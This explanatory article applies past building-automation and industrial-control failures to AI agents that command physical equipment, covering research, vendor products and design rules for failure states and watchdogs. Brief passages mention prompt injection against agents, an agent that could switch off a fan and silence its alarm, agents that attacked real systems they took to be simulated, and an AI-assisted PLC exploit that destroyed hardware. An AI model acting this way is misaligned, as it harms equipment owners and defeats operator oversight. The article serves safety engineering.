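# Lessons from Building Automation and Industrial Control Failures for AI Agents That Control Equipment

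## How control software moves equipment, and what AI agents are now allowed to do

In building automation and industrial control, computers run physical equipment such as boilers, fans, pumps, door locks and chemical plants. Engineers have worked in both fields for decades, and software failures there have injured people, wrecked machinery or left staff unable to command their own equipment. Companies have now begun to let AI agents choose some of the commands. An AI agent here means a system, built on a language model (the kind of model behind ChatGPT) or another learned model, that chooses and issues commands itself. Its commands go through the same controllers, wires and valves as any others, so the older failures matter to anyone who installs an agent or has to approve one.

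### One room and one valve

A radiator heats a room with hot water from a boiler in the basement. A sensor on the wall sends the temperature to a controller, the computer that reads sensors and commands equipment. Someone has entered 21 °C as the setpoint, the value the controller is meant to maintain. When the sensor reads 19 °C, the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, gets an error of two degrees, and calculates how far to open the valve on the radiator pipe. A small motor then moves the valve. The motor is an actuator, a device that turns a command into physical action. As the room warms over the next half hour, the reading rises and the controller partly closes the valve. This circuit, from sensor to controller to actuator and back to the sensor through the air of the room, is called a control loop.

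The simplest rule opens the valve in proportion to the error. At 25% per degree, an error of two degrees gives a half-open valve. But suppose that on a cold day the radiator needs a valve 25% open just to replace the heat the room loses. The valve stands at 25% only while the error is one degree, so the room settles at 20 °C and stays there. Many controllers therefore add a second term, which grows for as long as the room is too cold:

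valve opening = Kp × e + Ki × (e added up over time)

Here e is the setpoint minus the reading, and Kp and Ki are constants that an engineer tunes for the room. The second term removes the leftover degree. The loop depends completely on its sensor. If the sensor falls off the wall onto a cold window sill, the sum keeps growing until the valve is fully open, however hot the room gets.

In a factory or waterworks, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. A PLC that holds the water level in a tank by running a pump does much the same arithmetic as the room controller. In a large building, a building management system (BMS) links the controllers for heating, cooling, lighting and often doors. Staff use an operator screen to monitor readings and alarms and to change setpoints.

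Several other things surround the loop, and most of them matter only on a bad day. The valve has a failure state, the position it takes when it loses power, signal or its controller: a spring may push it open or closed, or it may stay where it was. The boiler has an interlock, a fixed rule in wiring or simple logic that blocks an action unless a condition holds, so that the burner cannot light unless water is flowing. It also has a protection system, equipment separate from normal control whose only job is to stop the process when a limit is crossed. On a boiler this can be a thermostat with its own sensor, which cuts the fuel when the water gets too hot, whatever the room controller commands. And there should be a manual override, a means by which a person's command replaces the automatic one, such as a knob on the valve or a "hand" setting on the operator screen. If the people entitled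 to command the equipment have no means left that works, the result is a loss of control by people. (Many would call this a lockout, but in industry that word means isolating a machine for maintenance.)

How much this matters depends on the time to harm, which is the time between a wrong action and the resulting damage or injury if nobody intervenes. A closed radiator valve may take hours to cause any harm, while firing a boiler without water can wreck it in minutes.

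### Where an agent attaches

Engineers usually draw a control system as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, use it in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control to show the levels where AI is typically used.

| Level | What sits there | In the heated building | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Wall sensor, valve motor | Source of data for models |
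| 1 | Local controllers, including PLCs | Room controller | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot odd readings |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Boiler-room screen | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | BMS server and its stored history | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Energy accounts, work orders, links to cloud services | Language models and agents for office work |

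According to the agencies, predictive models are the main type of AI used at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. Some products launched in 2026 reach lower levels.

An agent can connect to the stack in three ways. It can read the data and advise a person, who decides and acts. It can change setpoints, for example replacing the BMS's 21 °C with 20 °C, and leave the room controller to run the loop. Or it can command actuators directly, setting the valve position itself and bypassing the controller's calculation.

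The last two differ in practice when the agent stops. If the agent only writes setpoints, the control loop keeps running and holds the last value it was given. If the agent positions the valve itself, nothing controls the valve once the agent stops, unless someone has provided a fallback controller, which is simple conventional control that takes over when the agent is absent or rejected. A bad setpoint can still do harm, because a controller will hold a hospital ward at 12 °C as accurately as at 21 °C.

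Language models are also better suited to choosing setpoints than to running fast control loops because they respond slowly. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives timescales for heating and cooling loops that range from seconds, for a fast air damper, to several minutes, for deciding which chillers to run. Agents that reason in several steps add seconds or more to each decision. One chiller-control system in the survey needed about two seconds per step, which is fast enough for choosing chillers but too slow for the fastest loops.

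### What researchers have tried in real buildings

Neubauer and colleagues reviewed the evidence for different uses of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. On 1 April 2026 they searched Scopus, an index of scholarly publications, for peer-reviewed work in English since 2023. From the 142 records they found, they kept 66 studies that used a language model in a heating or cooling task and evaluated it in some way. Almost half, 32, were about building energy models, the simulations engineers use for design and retrofit. Only 15 were mainly about control.

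They then coded each study for how realistic its evidence was, how ready the system was for use, and who was responsible for the physical decision. To count as ready now, a system needed sustained or repeated use in normal building operation, under human oversight and without its own authority over safety-critical actions. No study met that standard. Three were rated near-term and 63 fit only for research. Four were pilots, meaning short deployments in a real building with measured results, and none reported sustained operation. Two of the four pilots describe the same office, so the 66 studies include three real deployments.

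That office trial is the only one of the three in which a model controlled heating and cooling. The model received overhead heat maps of the room, sensor data and comments from the occupants, and used them to set target temperatures. The trial ran in two periods totaling about seven and a half weeks, and reported energy savings were 47.9% when the language model worked without other methods. Because this result comes from one instrumented office over a short period, it is not a sound basis for budgeting in a different building and season. Of the other 13 control studies, 12 ran only in simulation and one used historical data. One of the simulated studies, on a hospital's chillers, was labeled a "field study", although its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant. Its gain over an expert's policy was 1.9%.

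On responsibility, the reviewers used four levels:

- the model advises and a person decides;
- the model produces something, such as code or a report, that a person reviews before use;
- the model issues commands without approval where little is at stake, as with comfort temperatures;
- the model issues commands without approval where safety is at stake, as with emergency ventilation or an emergency boiler shutdown.

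The reviewers found no studies at the fourth level and four at the third, none of which ran in a live building. They add that a model would need hard limits on its commands, fallback controllers and independent sensor checks before it could do more than advise, and that current prototypes lack these safeguards.

One person did all the coding for the review, and no second reader checked it. The search deliberately left out preprints and vendors' products, so it may have missed the most advanced systems as well as the failed ones. The most common models in the studies were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models are much more capable. This makes the review's findings on what models can do dated, but it has much less effect on the main finding, that hardly anyone had published a measured trial on live equipment. Neubauer and colleagues treat their classifications as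 temporary and think that revising them will require field testing, because better models alone won't be enough.

### What companies are selling

Vendors are ahead of the published research. In June 2026 Honeywell, one of the largest makers of control systems, introduced Experion Cognition, whose agents make recommendations and some automated decisions for the operator when a process starts to go wrong. According to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), the company demonstrated it live as a proof of concept at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The partners spoke of potential efficiency gains.

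Willow, a building software company, went further in September. Its "Control Agents" act directly on building equipment to run functional tests and adjust for schedules or occupancy. Each customer chooses how much autonomy the agents have, from proposing a change for approval to making it alone. The company lists human override, rollback and a full audit trail among the safeguards. Climate Control News' *Willow live in 47 countries* (2026) carries the company's own account. The new capabilities are live in 47 countries, but that figure doesn't measure how many customers let an agent act without approval.

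Honeywell launched Forge Cognition in October 2026. It adds AI agents and digital twins (live software models of the equipment) to a building's existing systems, and it has three modes: manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous. *AI platform for facility operations* (Climate Control News, 2026) describes the agents as helping operators to "autonomously coordinate actions" across supported systems. But Suresh Venkatarayalu, Honeywell's chief technology officer, said in an interview that the company had not yet enabled the autonomous mode (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*). Venkatarayalu expected people to stay in the loop for perhaps two to three years, after which customers would decide when to switch. Venkatarayalu also said, "I wouldn't deploy these agents without my control system in place."

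The first trial site was Voyager, a headquarters building of the chipmaker Nvidia, with roughly 750,000 square feet and about 900 pieces of equipment in the trial. The two companies agreed on five performance targets and gave themselves 90 days to show results. The agents sorted alarms, broke down the energy bill by floor, zone and hour, and flagged heating that seemed to run regardless of the weather. Lichtenberg reports that Honeywell estimated a possible saving of close to 10%, which the building had not yet achieved. The trial is evidence that the software can find waste, but it doesn't show what happens when the software controls equipment directly.

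Honeywell launched an industrial version on 26 October (dpa-AFX, *Honeywell Launches Forge Plant Cognition*, 2026). By mid-November, the autonomous mode for buildings was still the part of the product with the least evidence behind it. In *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex* (Lichtenberg, 2026), chief executive Vimal Kapur says that hospitals, data centres and refineries already run themselves "maybe 95%" of the way, with a person handling the exceptions. In April, Kapur had predicted systems "more augmented and less autonomous". If the 95% is roughly right, an agent adds little by taking over the routine loop, which a cheap controller already runs well. Vendors want agents to handle the exceptions, which people have so far kept for themselves.

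### Agents that already run valves

Some learned agents have acted on their own in chemical and gas plants for years. They use reinforcement learning rather than language models. In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and reward, usually on a simulator first.

The longest-running case is at a plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company. An agent from the control-system maker Yokogawa runs part of a distillation column there, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The agent controlled two valves for a full year from April 2022, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the agent, and called this the first time any plant had done so for direct control.

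Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a slow handover to the agent. Engineers built a dynamic model of the plant and trained the agent on it, returning to training when they could not explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear. Operators then read the agent's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system by hand. The agent was given control of the valves only after this period.

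A larger installation followed at Fadhili, a Saudi Arabian gas plant owned by the oil company Aramco. Several coordinated agents there control acid gas removal, which uses a chemical called amine to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. The engineers introduced the agents in three phases, again after training on a simulator, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, with far fewer manual interventions by operators. These are the supplier's figures, from an evaluation that was still under way.

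These plants are the best evidence so far that a learned agent can control real valves for a long time. It is less clear how much of this evidence applies to a language model controlling equipment in a building. The ENEOS agent had two valves and one narrow job, and engineers could compare its behaviour with a model of that one column. A language-model agent may have a login to a whole BMS, read work orders and manuals, and choose among hundreds of commands. Neubauer and colleagues also warn of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document change what the model does. The gradual handover and the decision to leave the old safety functions in place are easier to copy.

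### The decisions, in order

Anyone who gives an agent control of equipment, or who must approve it, has eight jobs to do:

1. Judge what each report of a past incident can prove before drawing a design rule from it.
2. Decide what every actuator does when power, network or controller fails.
3. Check that the readings the controller receives match the real equipment.
4. Limit the commands the agent can send, and add a shutdown that does not depend on it.
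5. Build manual controls that work when the agent does not.
6. Settle who can override whom, and who holds the passwords and keys.
7. Make sure that people notice a wrong action within the time to harm and can do something about it.
8. Test the agent together with the installed equipment before it gets control, as engineers do when commissioning any plant before handover, and test it again after every change.

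## Judging what an incident report can prove

Many design rules for control equipment began as lessons from an accident. If the account of the accident is wrong, the rule may be wrong too, or may address a problem that didn't exist. Before taking a rule from a case, a designer needs to know who investigated it, what evidence they could get and whether the account has changed since.

### Who investigated

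| Who wrote the account | What they can get | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Accident board or regulator | Often has legal power to demand records and testimony, and can examine the equipment | Covers few cases, mostly serious ones, and may take years |
| The operator's own review | Logs, drawings and the staff who were there | The operator may fear lawsuits, and decides what to publish |
| Security firm | Malicious code, network data, comparisons between customers | Sells protection, and may know little about the physical process |
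| Press | Interviews and official statements within hours | Early sources may be wrong, and corrections reach fewer readers |

Accident boards are usually the best source on how equipment failed. The US Chemical Safety Board, for example, can subpoena witnesses and documents, which no reporter or security firm can do. It also helps to check where each account got its facts, because five articles that rely on one press conference amount to one piece of evidence.

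### Four questions to ask of every case

1. What command did the equipment receive, and who or what sent it?
2. What did the controller's data show about the equipment, and was it true?
3. What did people try, and did it work?
4. What finally stopped the harm?

If a tank overflows because a broken sensor showed it half empty and kept the pump running, the lesson is about sensors. If the sensor was right but someone had typed in the wrong level, a second sensor would not have helped. The answer to the third question shows whether the manual override worked when someone needed it. The answer to the fourth shows whether harm was avoided by a protection or by luck, such as nobody being nearby when a spill happened. A source that answers only two of the questions can still support a rule, but only on those two points.

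### The Oldsmar water plant, 2021

On Friday 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide go from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, controls the water's acidity and causes burns in high doses. The operator immediately put the setpoint back. The following Monday, the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said at a press conference that someone had broken into the plant's computers remotely, and media around the world reported an attempt to poison a town. Officials said the public had never been in danger. KPBS (2021) reported that the plant had alarms for changes in acidity and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach any customer.

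The evidence for an intruder has since weakened. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, the official US advisory, opens by stating as fact that unidentified actors gained access. The same paragraph now ends by stating that the FBI could not confirm that a targeted intrusion started the incident. That sentence is missing from MD-RWA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, which seems to be an earlier copy of the summary, posted online by a rural water association. The advisory's revision history ends on 12 February 2021 and doesn't include the change.

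In March 2023 Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, told a conference that the FBI had spent four months on the case and concluded that no attack took place. He said the employee who reported the change had probably made it by mistake, and fixed it in two minutes. ABC Action News' headline, *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened*, goes further than the FBI did. The bureau told CyberScoop only that it could not confirm an intrusion (*Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*). The sheriff's office said the case was still open. Braithwaite was also an interested party because he ran the city at the time, though he admitted that state officers had found many weaknesses in its security.

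WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, had raised a simpler possibility early on, that an operator meant to change 100 to 111 but typed the new digits without deleting the old zeros. That would produce the reported figure of 11100, but the explanation is still a guess.

Others later built on the first version. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) used public sources to reconstruct the reported attack, listing six techniques and 23 signs that staff might have noticed. All of these assume an intruder, but the laboratory had no new evidence that there was one. It has not updated the report. According to CyberScoop, Oldsmar was also cited by the head of CISA when arguing for a $1 billion grant programme and by an Environmental Protection Agency official when announcing new rules for water utilities.

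The security firm Dragos handled its part better. It found that a computer on the city's network had visited a Florida water contractor's infected website on the morning of the incident. Dragos warned its customers on 17 February and kept investigating. It then found that the site's malicious code had collected browser details from more than 1,000 computers, probably to help a network of hijacked machines pass for ordinary users, and had nothing to do with the lye. Dragos' *When Intrusions Don't Align* explains why the coincidence looked so convincing.

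Most of the four questions can still be answered for Oldsmar. The control system accepted a setpoint 111 times the normal one. No account suggests that a sensor was wrong. The operator prevented any harm by correcting the setpoint within minutes, so nobody found out whether the acidity alarms would have worked. Because nobody has established who entered the setpoint, the case is poor evidence for a rule about remote access, though such a rule may be sensible. It is good evidence that equipment should refuse a dose a hundred times too high, since that dose is equally dangerous whether an intruder, a tired operator or an AI agent requests it. CISA's advice includes choosing a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose.

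### The Austrian hotel, 2017

In January 2017 news sites reported that hackers had taken over the door locks of the Seehotel Jägerwirt, a four-star hotel in the Austrian Alps, and some had guests trapped in their rooms. The hotel really had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals disable computers and demand payment to restore them. It paid about €1,500. What happened at the doors is less clear:

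- Morris (2017), in *Hackers Hijack Hotel’s Smart Locks, Demand Ransom*, reported that guests could not get into their rooms. The same article carried the managing director's denial that anyone had been locked in.
- *Hackers Use New Tactic at Austrian Hotel* put the number of guests locked out at about a dozen.
- IFSEC Global quoted the director as saying that "nobody was locked in or out", and that for one day the hotel could not make new key cards. The article still opened with guests locked out of their rooms.
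- In Hotel Management's *Austrian hotel ditching keycards after being hit by hackers*, the co-manager says that new arrivals waited "a couple hours" for keys and had champagne or went skiing in the meantime.

Infopackets' *Hotel Ditches Key Cards After Ransomware Attack* traces the error to somewhere between a news agency's rewrite of the hotel's press release and the English translations. Security specialists also repeated the story, and by 31 January readers were posting corrections under Schneier's *IoT Ransomware against Austrian Hotel* (2017).

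The correction also has a weakness, because it comes almost entirely from the hotel's managers, who had good reason to reassure future guests. But the director also pointed out that fire codes require electronic hotel locks to open from the inside even when the system fails, which anyone can check by testing a door. It is harder to establish whether a few guests were locked out.

None of these accounts describes a command to lock a particular door. The hotel said that the system that programs key cards failed and that staff got it back by paying. The case supports the modest rule that a building needs a second way to issue keys, but it is not evidence that hackers can trap people in their rooms.

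### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

In July 2021, ransomware hit the control computer of a wastewater plant in Maine. Staff ran the plant manually, using local controls and making more frequent rounds, until the computer was restored. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* covers this in two sentences. This little-known incident is better evidence about manual control than the Oldsmar incident.

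Successes like this and near misses seldom become news, so the public record consists mostly of failures. If a search finds ten cases in which a manual override did not work, those cases can show how overrides fail. To calculate a failure rate, an engineer would also need to know how many times people had used such an override, and nobody collects that figure.

Published totals have the same problem. The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026) counted 57 cyber attacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, down from 76 in 2024. (OT, or operational technology, means the computers that run physical equipment.) Those totals depend on the report's rules, which cover only deliberate attacks that became public, in manufacturing, building automation, transport and other heavy industry. The rules exclude mistakes, equipment faults and software faults, so the Taum Sauk reservoir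 in Missouri, which overflowed and burst in 2005 without any attacker, would not count. An attack that touched only office computers does count if production stopped. In December 2025, attackers broke into more than 30 Polish wind and solar sites and wrecked some of the control equipment, but the report left this out as a near miss because the power stayed on.

In 65% of the cases, public reports did not explain how the attack disrupted operations, so the data leaves the first of the four questions unanswered for most cases.

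The trend is also uncertain. Ginter and colleagues write that attacks by governments and politically motivated hackers doubled. Peterson (2026), in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, points out that they rose from 7 to 14, and that attacks by governments alone fell from 6 to 3. Peterson considers percentages useless for numbers this small. Known ransomware cases fell from 45 to 23, a larger drop than in the total. Some of the drop may be due to companies reporting less. Ginter, in *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025*, suggests that they now disclose as little as the law allows for fear of lawsuits.

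Ginter and colleagues doubt that many serious cases go unreported, partly because a blackout or a closed factory is hard to hide. They also cite a survey of 330 people in industrial security, about ten of whom reported an incident in the past year that had degraded or stopped an engineering system. They treat ten as a small number, but it is 3% of respondents. At that rate, 1,900 industrial organisations would produce 57 cases a year, and far more than 1,900 exist. The survey includes staff errors and minor disruptions, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the count of 57. Even so, the survey is weak evidence that few cases go unreported. Waterfall, the company that produced the count, also sells the kind of hardware that the report recommends.

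The count establishes that at least 57 such attacks happened, and that most of those with a known attacker were ransomware. It can't be used to estimate the risk to a particular building or to judge whether any safeguard works. People who repeat the number tend to leave out the rules for what counted. For example, TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* gives the figure as "just 57 globally in 2025" without explaining which attacks were included.

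### Whether old lessons apply to AI agents

Almost all the well-documented cases involve fixed logic, meaning programs that follow rules an engineer wrote. Their lessons arguably apply to agents too, because most of the system stays the same. When an agent sends the commands, valves still jam, sensors still drift, a pump that can deliver a lethal dose can still do so, and a night-shift operator still has to notice the problem.

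One argument against is that fixed logic fails repeatably. In the words of Ginter and colleagues, "software fails predictably": the same attack on the same flaw always has the same result, so they treat it as a design fault and not as a matter of probability. An engineer can reproduce such a fault, fix it and check the fix. A language model may respond differently to the same readings on two occasions, because it usually picks its words with some randomness and because earlier messages affect the answer. One clean test therefore proves much less. If an agent makes no errors in n independent runs, a rough upper limit on its true error rate, at 95% confidence, is:

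highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

An agent that completes 100 runs without an error could still have an error rate of 3%. If it sends a command every 15 minutes, or 96 a day, that is nearly three wrong commands a day. So the usual way of closing an incident, by finding and fixing the bug, does not work as well for agents. Lessons about pump sizes, failure states and separate shutdowns still apply, because these work the same way on every run.

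Agents also take instructions from text, so they are open to prompt injection even when they are properly logged in. PLCs don't have this weakness because they don't interpret natural language. Older security lessons are still necessary but no longer enough, because they are mostly about keeping out unauthorized users, and prompt injection may not involve unauthorized access. A limit on the equipment still works because it applies regardless of why the agent sent the command.

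An agent may also be able to do many more things than a room controller, which can only open its valve too far or not far enough. An agent with access to a whole BMS could turn off a fan and silence the alarm that would have reported it. In 2026, some agents attacked real computer systems that they took to be simulated. A hazard review can therefore start with a list of past accidents but must go beyond it. Identifying the worst the equipment could do and blocking that is safer than forbidding the commands that caused trouble before. The objections about text and range of action apply only weakly to an agent as narrow as the one at ENEOS Materials.

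Few cases of AI damaging control equipment have been reported yet. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* describes one from a security laboratory, where researchers used the AI model Claude to adapt an attack from one PLC model to another and accidentally destroyed hardware. The AI-generated entry doesn't explain which command did the damage or whether anyone tried to stop it. It shows that adapting an attack with AI can break a device, but it doesn't support any design rule.

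Agents also have an advantage over a room controller, which cannot tell that its sensor has fallen off the wall. An agent might notice by comparing the reading with the one from the room next door. It might also read that a technician is working on the fan it was about to start. Agents might have prevented some past failures, but the incident records can't show how many because no agent was there. An agent that catches a bad reading on one run may also miss it on the next, so it is useful as an additional check on the sensors, with the independent sensor and the fixed limit still in place.

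## Deciding what equipment does when power, network or controller fails

An actuator always does something when its commands stop, even if nobody has decided what. A valve may spring shut, a door may unlock, and a pump may keep running because the last command it received was to start. Engineers should choose the failure state of each actuator before they connect an agent to it.

### Listing the ways to lose control

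The work starts with a list of every actuator the agent can affect, directly or through a setpoint. For each one, an engineer then goes through the ways of losing control, because they can have different results:

- The actuator loses power. Its motor stops, and a spring, if it has one, moves the valve.
- The signal wire breaks while the power stays on. Many building actuators take a signal between 0 and 10 volts, where 0 means closed. A cut wire also gives 0 volts, so the valve closes as if someone had told it to. Industrial plants often use a current of 4 to 20 milliamps instead, so that zero can only mean a fault.
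- The controller freezes. Its outputs may stay at their last values, and the spring never acts because the actuator still has power.
- The network or the central server fails. Local controllers keep running but may miss a schedule, or a reading from elsewhere such as the outdoor temperature.
- The agent stops, replies late or sends something unusable.
- Power comes back. Equipment may start while someone is working on it, or not start at all, like the chillers at one of Microsoft's Azure data centres.

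When power, network or controller fails, equipment can open (or turn on), close (or turn off), hold its last position, or switch to local fallback control. Holding the last position may be fine for five minutes but dangerous by morning, because conditions change. Local fallback control is usually better as long as the local controller and its sensor have power. They may lose it in a blackout, so most actuators need one response for lost power and another for lost commands.

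The usual device for handling lost power is a spring-return actuator. Its motor winds a spring while moving a valve, and when the power fails, the spring drives the valve back to whichever end the installer chose. In cold climates, the valve on a ventilation unit's heating coil often springs open, because still water in the coil can freeze and burst the pipes. But a blackout also stops the pump that pushes hot water through the coil, so the outdoor air damper has to spring closed as well.

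These are plausible choices for a building in a cold climate, with a condition that would make each one wrong:

| Equipment | If it loses power | If it loses its commands | When this is the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating-coil valve | Springs open | Local control at a fixed air temperature | The coil carries steam, which can overheat the air |
| Burner gas valve | Springs closed | Closes, unless the boiler has its own working controls | Nobody comes before the pipes freeze |
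| Pump filling a tank | Stops | Local level control, with a separate high-level cut-off | The tank supplies fire sprinklers |
| Corridor lights | Battery lights come on | On, with a local switch | The failure lasts for months |
| Exit door | Opens from inside | Opens from inside | Rarely, as in a prison, where staff must be able to release people |

### Door locks

Suppliers sell electric locks as "fail-safe" or "fail-secure". A fail-safe lock, such as the common electromagnet that holds a door only while current flows, releases when it loses power. A fail-secure lock needs current to release, so the door stays locked from the outside in a power cut. The names can mislead because "safe" refers to people who need to get through the door. A fail-safe lock on a hospital's drug store would leave the drugs accessible to anyone during a blackout.

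An exit door can have either kind of lock, as long as people inside can always get out. Fire codes like those the Austrian hotel's director cited require this, because a fire can cut the power and the network when everyone needs to leave. With a fail-secure lock, a handle or push bar pulls the latch back mechanically. An electromagnetic lock has no latch, so the door needs a button or sensor that cuts the current directly, and the fire alarm must be able to cut it too. Neither connection should pass through the BMS or the agent. An agent may decide who can come in, but it should have no command that stops anyone leaving. Staff can test a door by switching off the network and trying to leave, first with the lock's power on and then with it off.

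Designers also need to decide how people will get through locked doors when the network fails. If a door controller has to check every card against a central server, a network failure can keep out the people who have come to repair the network. In Facebook's 2021 outage, engineers were slow to reach the equipment they had to fix. Many door controllers store a list of valid cards so that they can still admit people when the network is down.

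### Watchdog timers

A spring return doesn't act when a controller freezes, so engineers add a watchdog timer, a countdown that working equipment has to keep restarting. If it reaches zero, the timer triggers a fixed response, such as switching to the fallback controller. With an AI agent, the watchdog belongs in the local controller, and only a valid new command should restart it. A "still running" message isn't enough, because one part of a program can keep sending it after the part that chooses commands has hung.

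The timeout has to leave enough time for everything that follows it:

timeout + switching time + actuator travel time ≤ time to harm ÷ 2

The time to harm is usually an estimate, so halving it leaves a margin for error. Suppose an agent directly sets the position of a heating-coil valve, and the engineers estimate that the coil could freeze five minutes after the valve closes. Half of that is 150 seconds. If the fallback controller takes 10 seconds to start and the valve takes 90 seconds to open, the timeout can be at most 50 seconds.

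The timeout also can't be so short that ordinary delays repeatedly trigger the fallback. If the agent sends a command every 15 seconds and the longest delay in a month of logs is 8 seconds, one lost message can stretch the gap between commands to 2 × 15 + 8 = 38 seconds. A timeout of 45 seconds allows for that gap and is still below the upper limit.

If the agent needs a minute for each decision, one lost message leaves a gap of at least 120 seconds, and no timeout will work. That agent should not position the valve, but it can set the target air temperature and leave the valve to a local controller. A timeout of about an hour is then reasonable if the target temperature is safe to hold that long. This calculation helps decide where to attach the agent, so it is worth doing before buying the product.

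A watchdog timer only detects when commands stop arriving. An agent that sends a wrong command every 15 seconds will keep resetting the timer, so the equipment still needs fixed limits on the commands it accepts.

### The cooling system that shut itself off

Engineers often design valves to close when power fails. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, this design contributed to a reactor losing cooling.

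Unit 1 had two isolation condensers, tanks of water that could cool the reactor without pumps. Steam from the reactor condensed in pipes inside the tanks, and the water ran back to the reactor. Each circuit had four motor-driven valves. A broken pipe would have let reactor coolant escape, so the protective logic closed the valves if it detected a break. It also closed them if the control power failed, because the plant couldn't detect a break without it.

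On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and about 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded its generators and batteries. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the loss of power shut down Unit 1's isolation condenser through its "failsafe control logic", and the unit lost essentially all its cooling. The control room indicators had also failed, and the operators at first assumed the condenser was working.

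Investigators can't say exactly how far the valves closed. *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011), by the plant's owner, TEPCO, concludes from the water level in one tank that some steam must still have been getting through after the tsunami. The level had fallen from about 80% to 65%, and most of that loss must have happened after the tsunami came, because the water had only just reached boiling point by then. The Science Council of Japan (2017) judged that the valves had almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. Both accounts fit a slightly open valve, and TEPCO also thought the condenser did little. Its inspectors found no leak in the condenser's pipes outside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor.

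At about 18:00 some battery power returned, and an indicator lamp showed that a normally open valve was closed. The operators opened two valves at 18:18 and saw steam, but it soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed one of the valves again, partly because they feared the tank was running dry, and they did not reopen it until 21:30.

The first condenser was lost because a rule closed its valves on failure. Operators had shut off the other before the tsunami because the reactor was cooling too quickly. Its valve held its last position when power failed, so it stayed closed, and they could not open it without power.

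Closing was a reasonable choice for other valves at the same reactor. The main steam valves shut at 14:48 when outside power failed, which is listed as "Fail Close" in a timeline from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The National Research Council points out that closing them limited the possible loss of coolant and release of radioactivity. But it also ended the reactor's normal cooling through the turbine system, which made the isolation condensers more important.

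The tsunami was a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several supposedly independent devices at once. An engineer who fills in a table of failure states one row at a time will miss this problem, so they should then read down the columns and ask what would still work in a blackout, a flood or an internet outage. A spring is not enough for a valve that can be dangerous either open or closed. Such a valve needs its own backup power, or a handwheel that people can reach in the conditions they are likely to face.

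### The school that could not turn off its lights

A failure state can also be acceptable for a short outage but not a long one. Minnechaug Regional High School in Massachusetts was rebuilt in 2012 with energy-saving networked lighting. In August 2021 the system failed, and the lights came on and stayed on until February 2023.

The choice of "on" was deliberate. The Hampden-Wilbraham Regional School District (2022) described it as a safety measure. *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* (Kennedy, 2023) reports that the superintendent gave a fire as the example of when this would matter. People can find their way out of a lit building. But nobody had provided a way to end the failure state without repairing the system.

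The lights at a Massachusetts high school were stuck on after its lighting system failed. In Cristantiello's *This Mass. high school’s lights have been stuck on* (2023), the facilities director recalls that the software had been corrupted before but had always recovered after a restart. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Mitigating Risks from Smart Technology in School Buildings* (2023) attributes the final failure to malware on the lighting server. It also found that the school had no administrative access to the server, no backup software and no override switch.

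The district could not override the lights without shutting down other essential systems, and a consultant was unable to add a timer or switch to the software. The installer had changed hands several times, and its new owner took weeks to find anyone who knew the system. A full replacement would have cost about $1.2 million. The district ordered a partial one, which arrived late because of parts shortages. Meanwhile, staff switched off circuit breakers for the outdoor lights every day and removed bulbs from classrooms.

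The Inspector General estimated that the extra electricity and repairs cost up to $150,000. The system may have saved more than that, since a district official told Kennedy's source that it had cut bills by about $2,000 a month for ten years, or $240,000 in all. Installing it to save energy was reasonable, but it should have had a local switch, as the replacement system does. Every entry in the failure-state table should therefore include how long the equipment can stay in that state and how staff can end it without the vendor.

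### Equipment that depends on someone else's computers

The school owned the server at Minnechaug, but a lot of newer equipment depends on a supplier's software or on computers in a distant data centre. The owner may discover this dependence only when something goes wrong.

In December 2015 the thermostat maker Nest sent its customers a software update with a bug that took about two weeks to appear. The bug drained thermostat batteries, and the heating went off. *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*, a New York Times article carried by NDTV, describes a family who had set the heating to 70°F (21°C) and woke at 4 a.m. to find the baby's room at 64°F (18°C). Another owner, quoted in Green Building Advisor's *Nest Glitch Leaves Some Homeowners Cold*, found no way to turn up the heat by hand.

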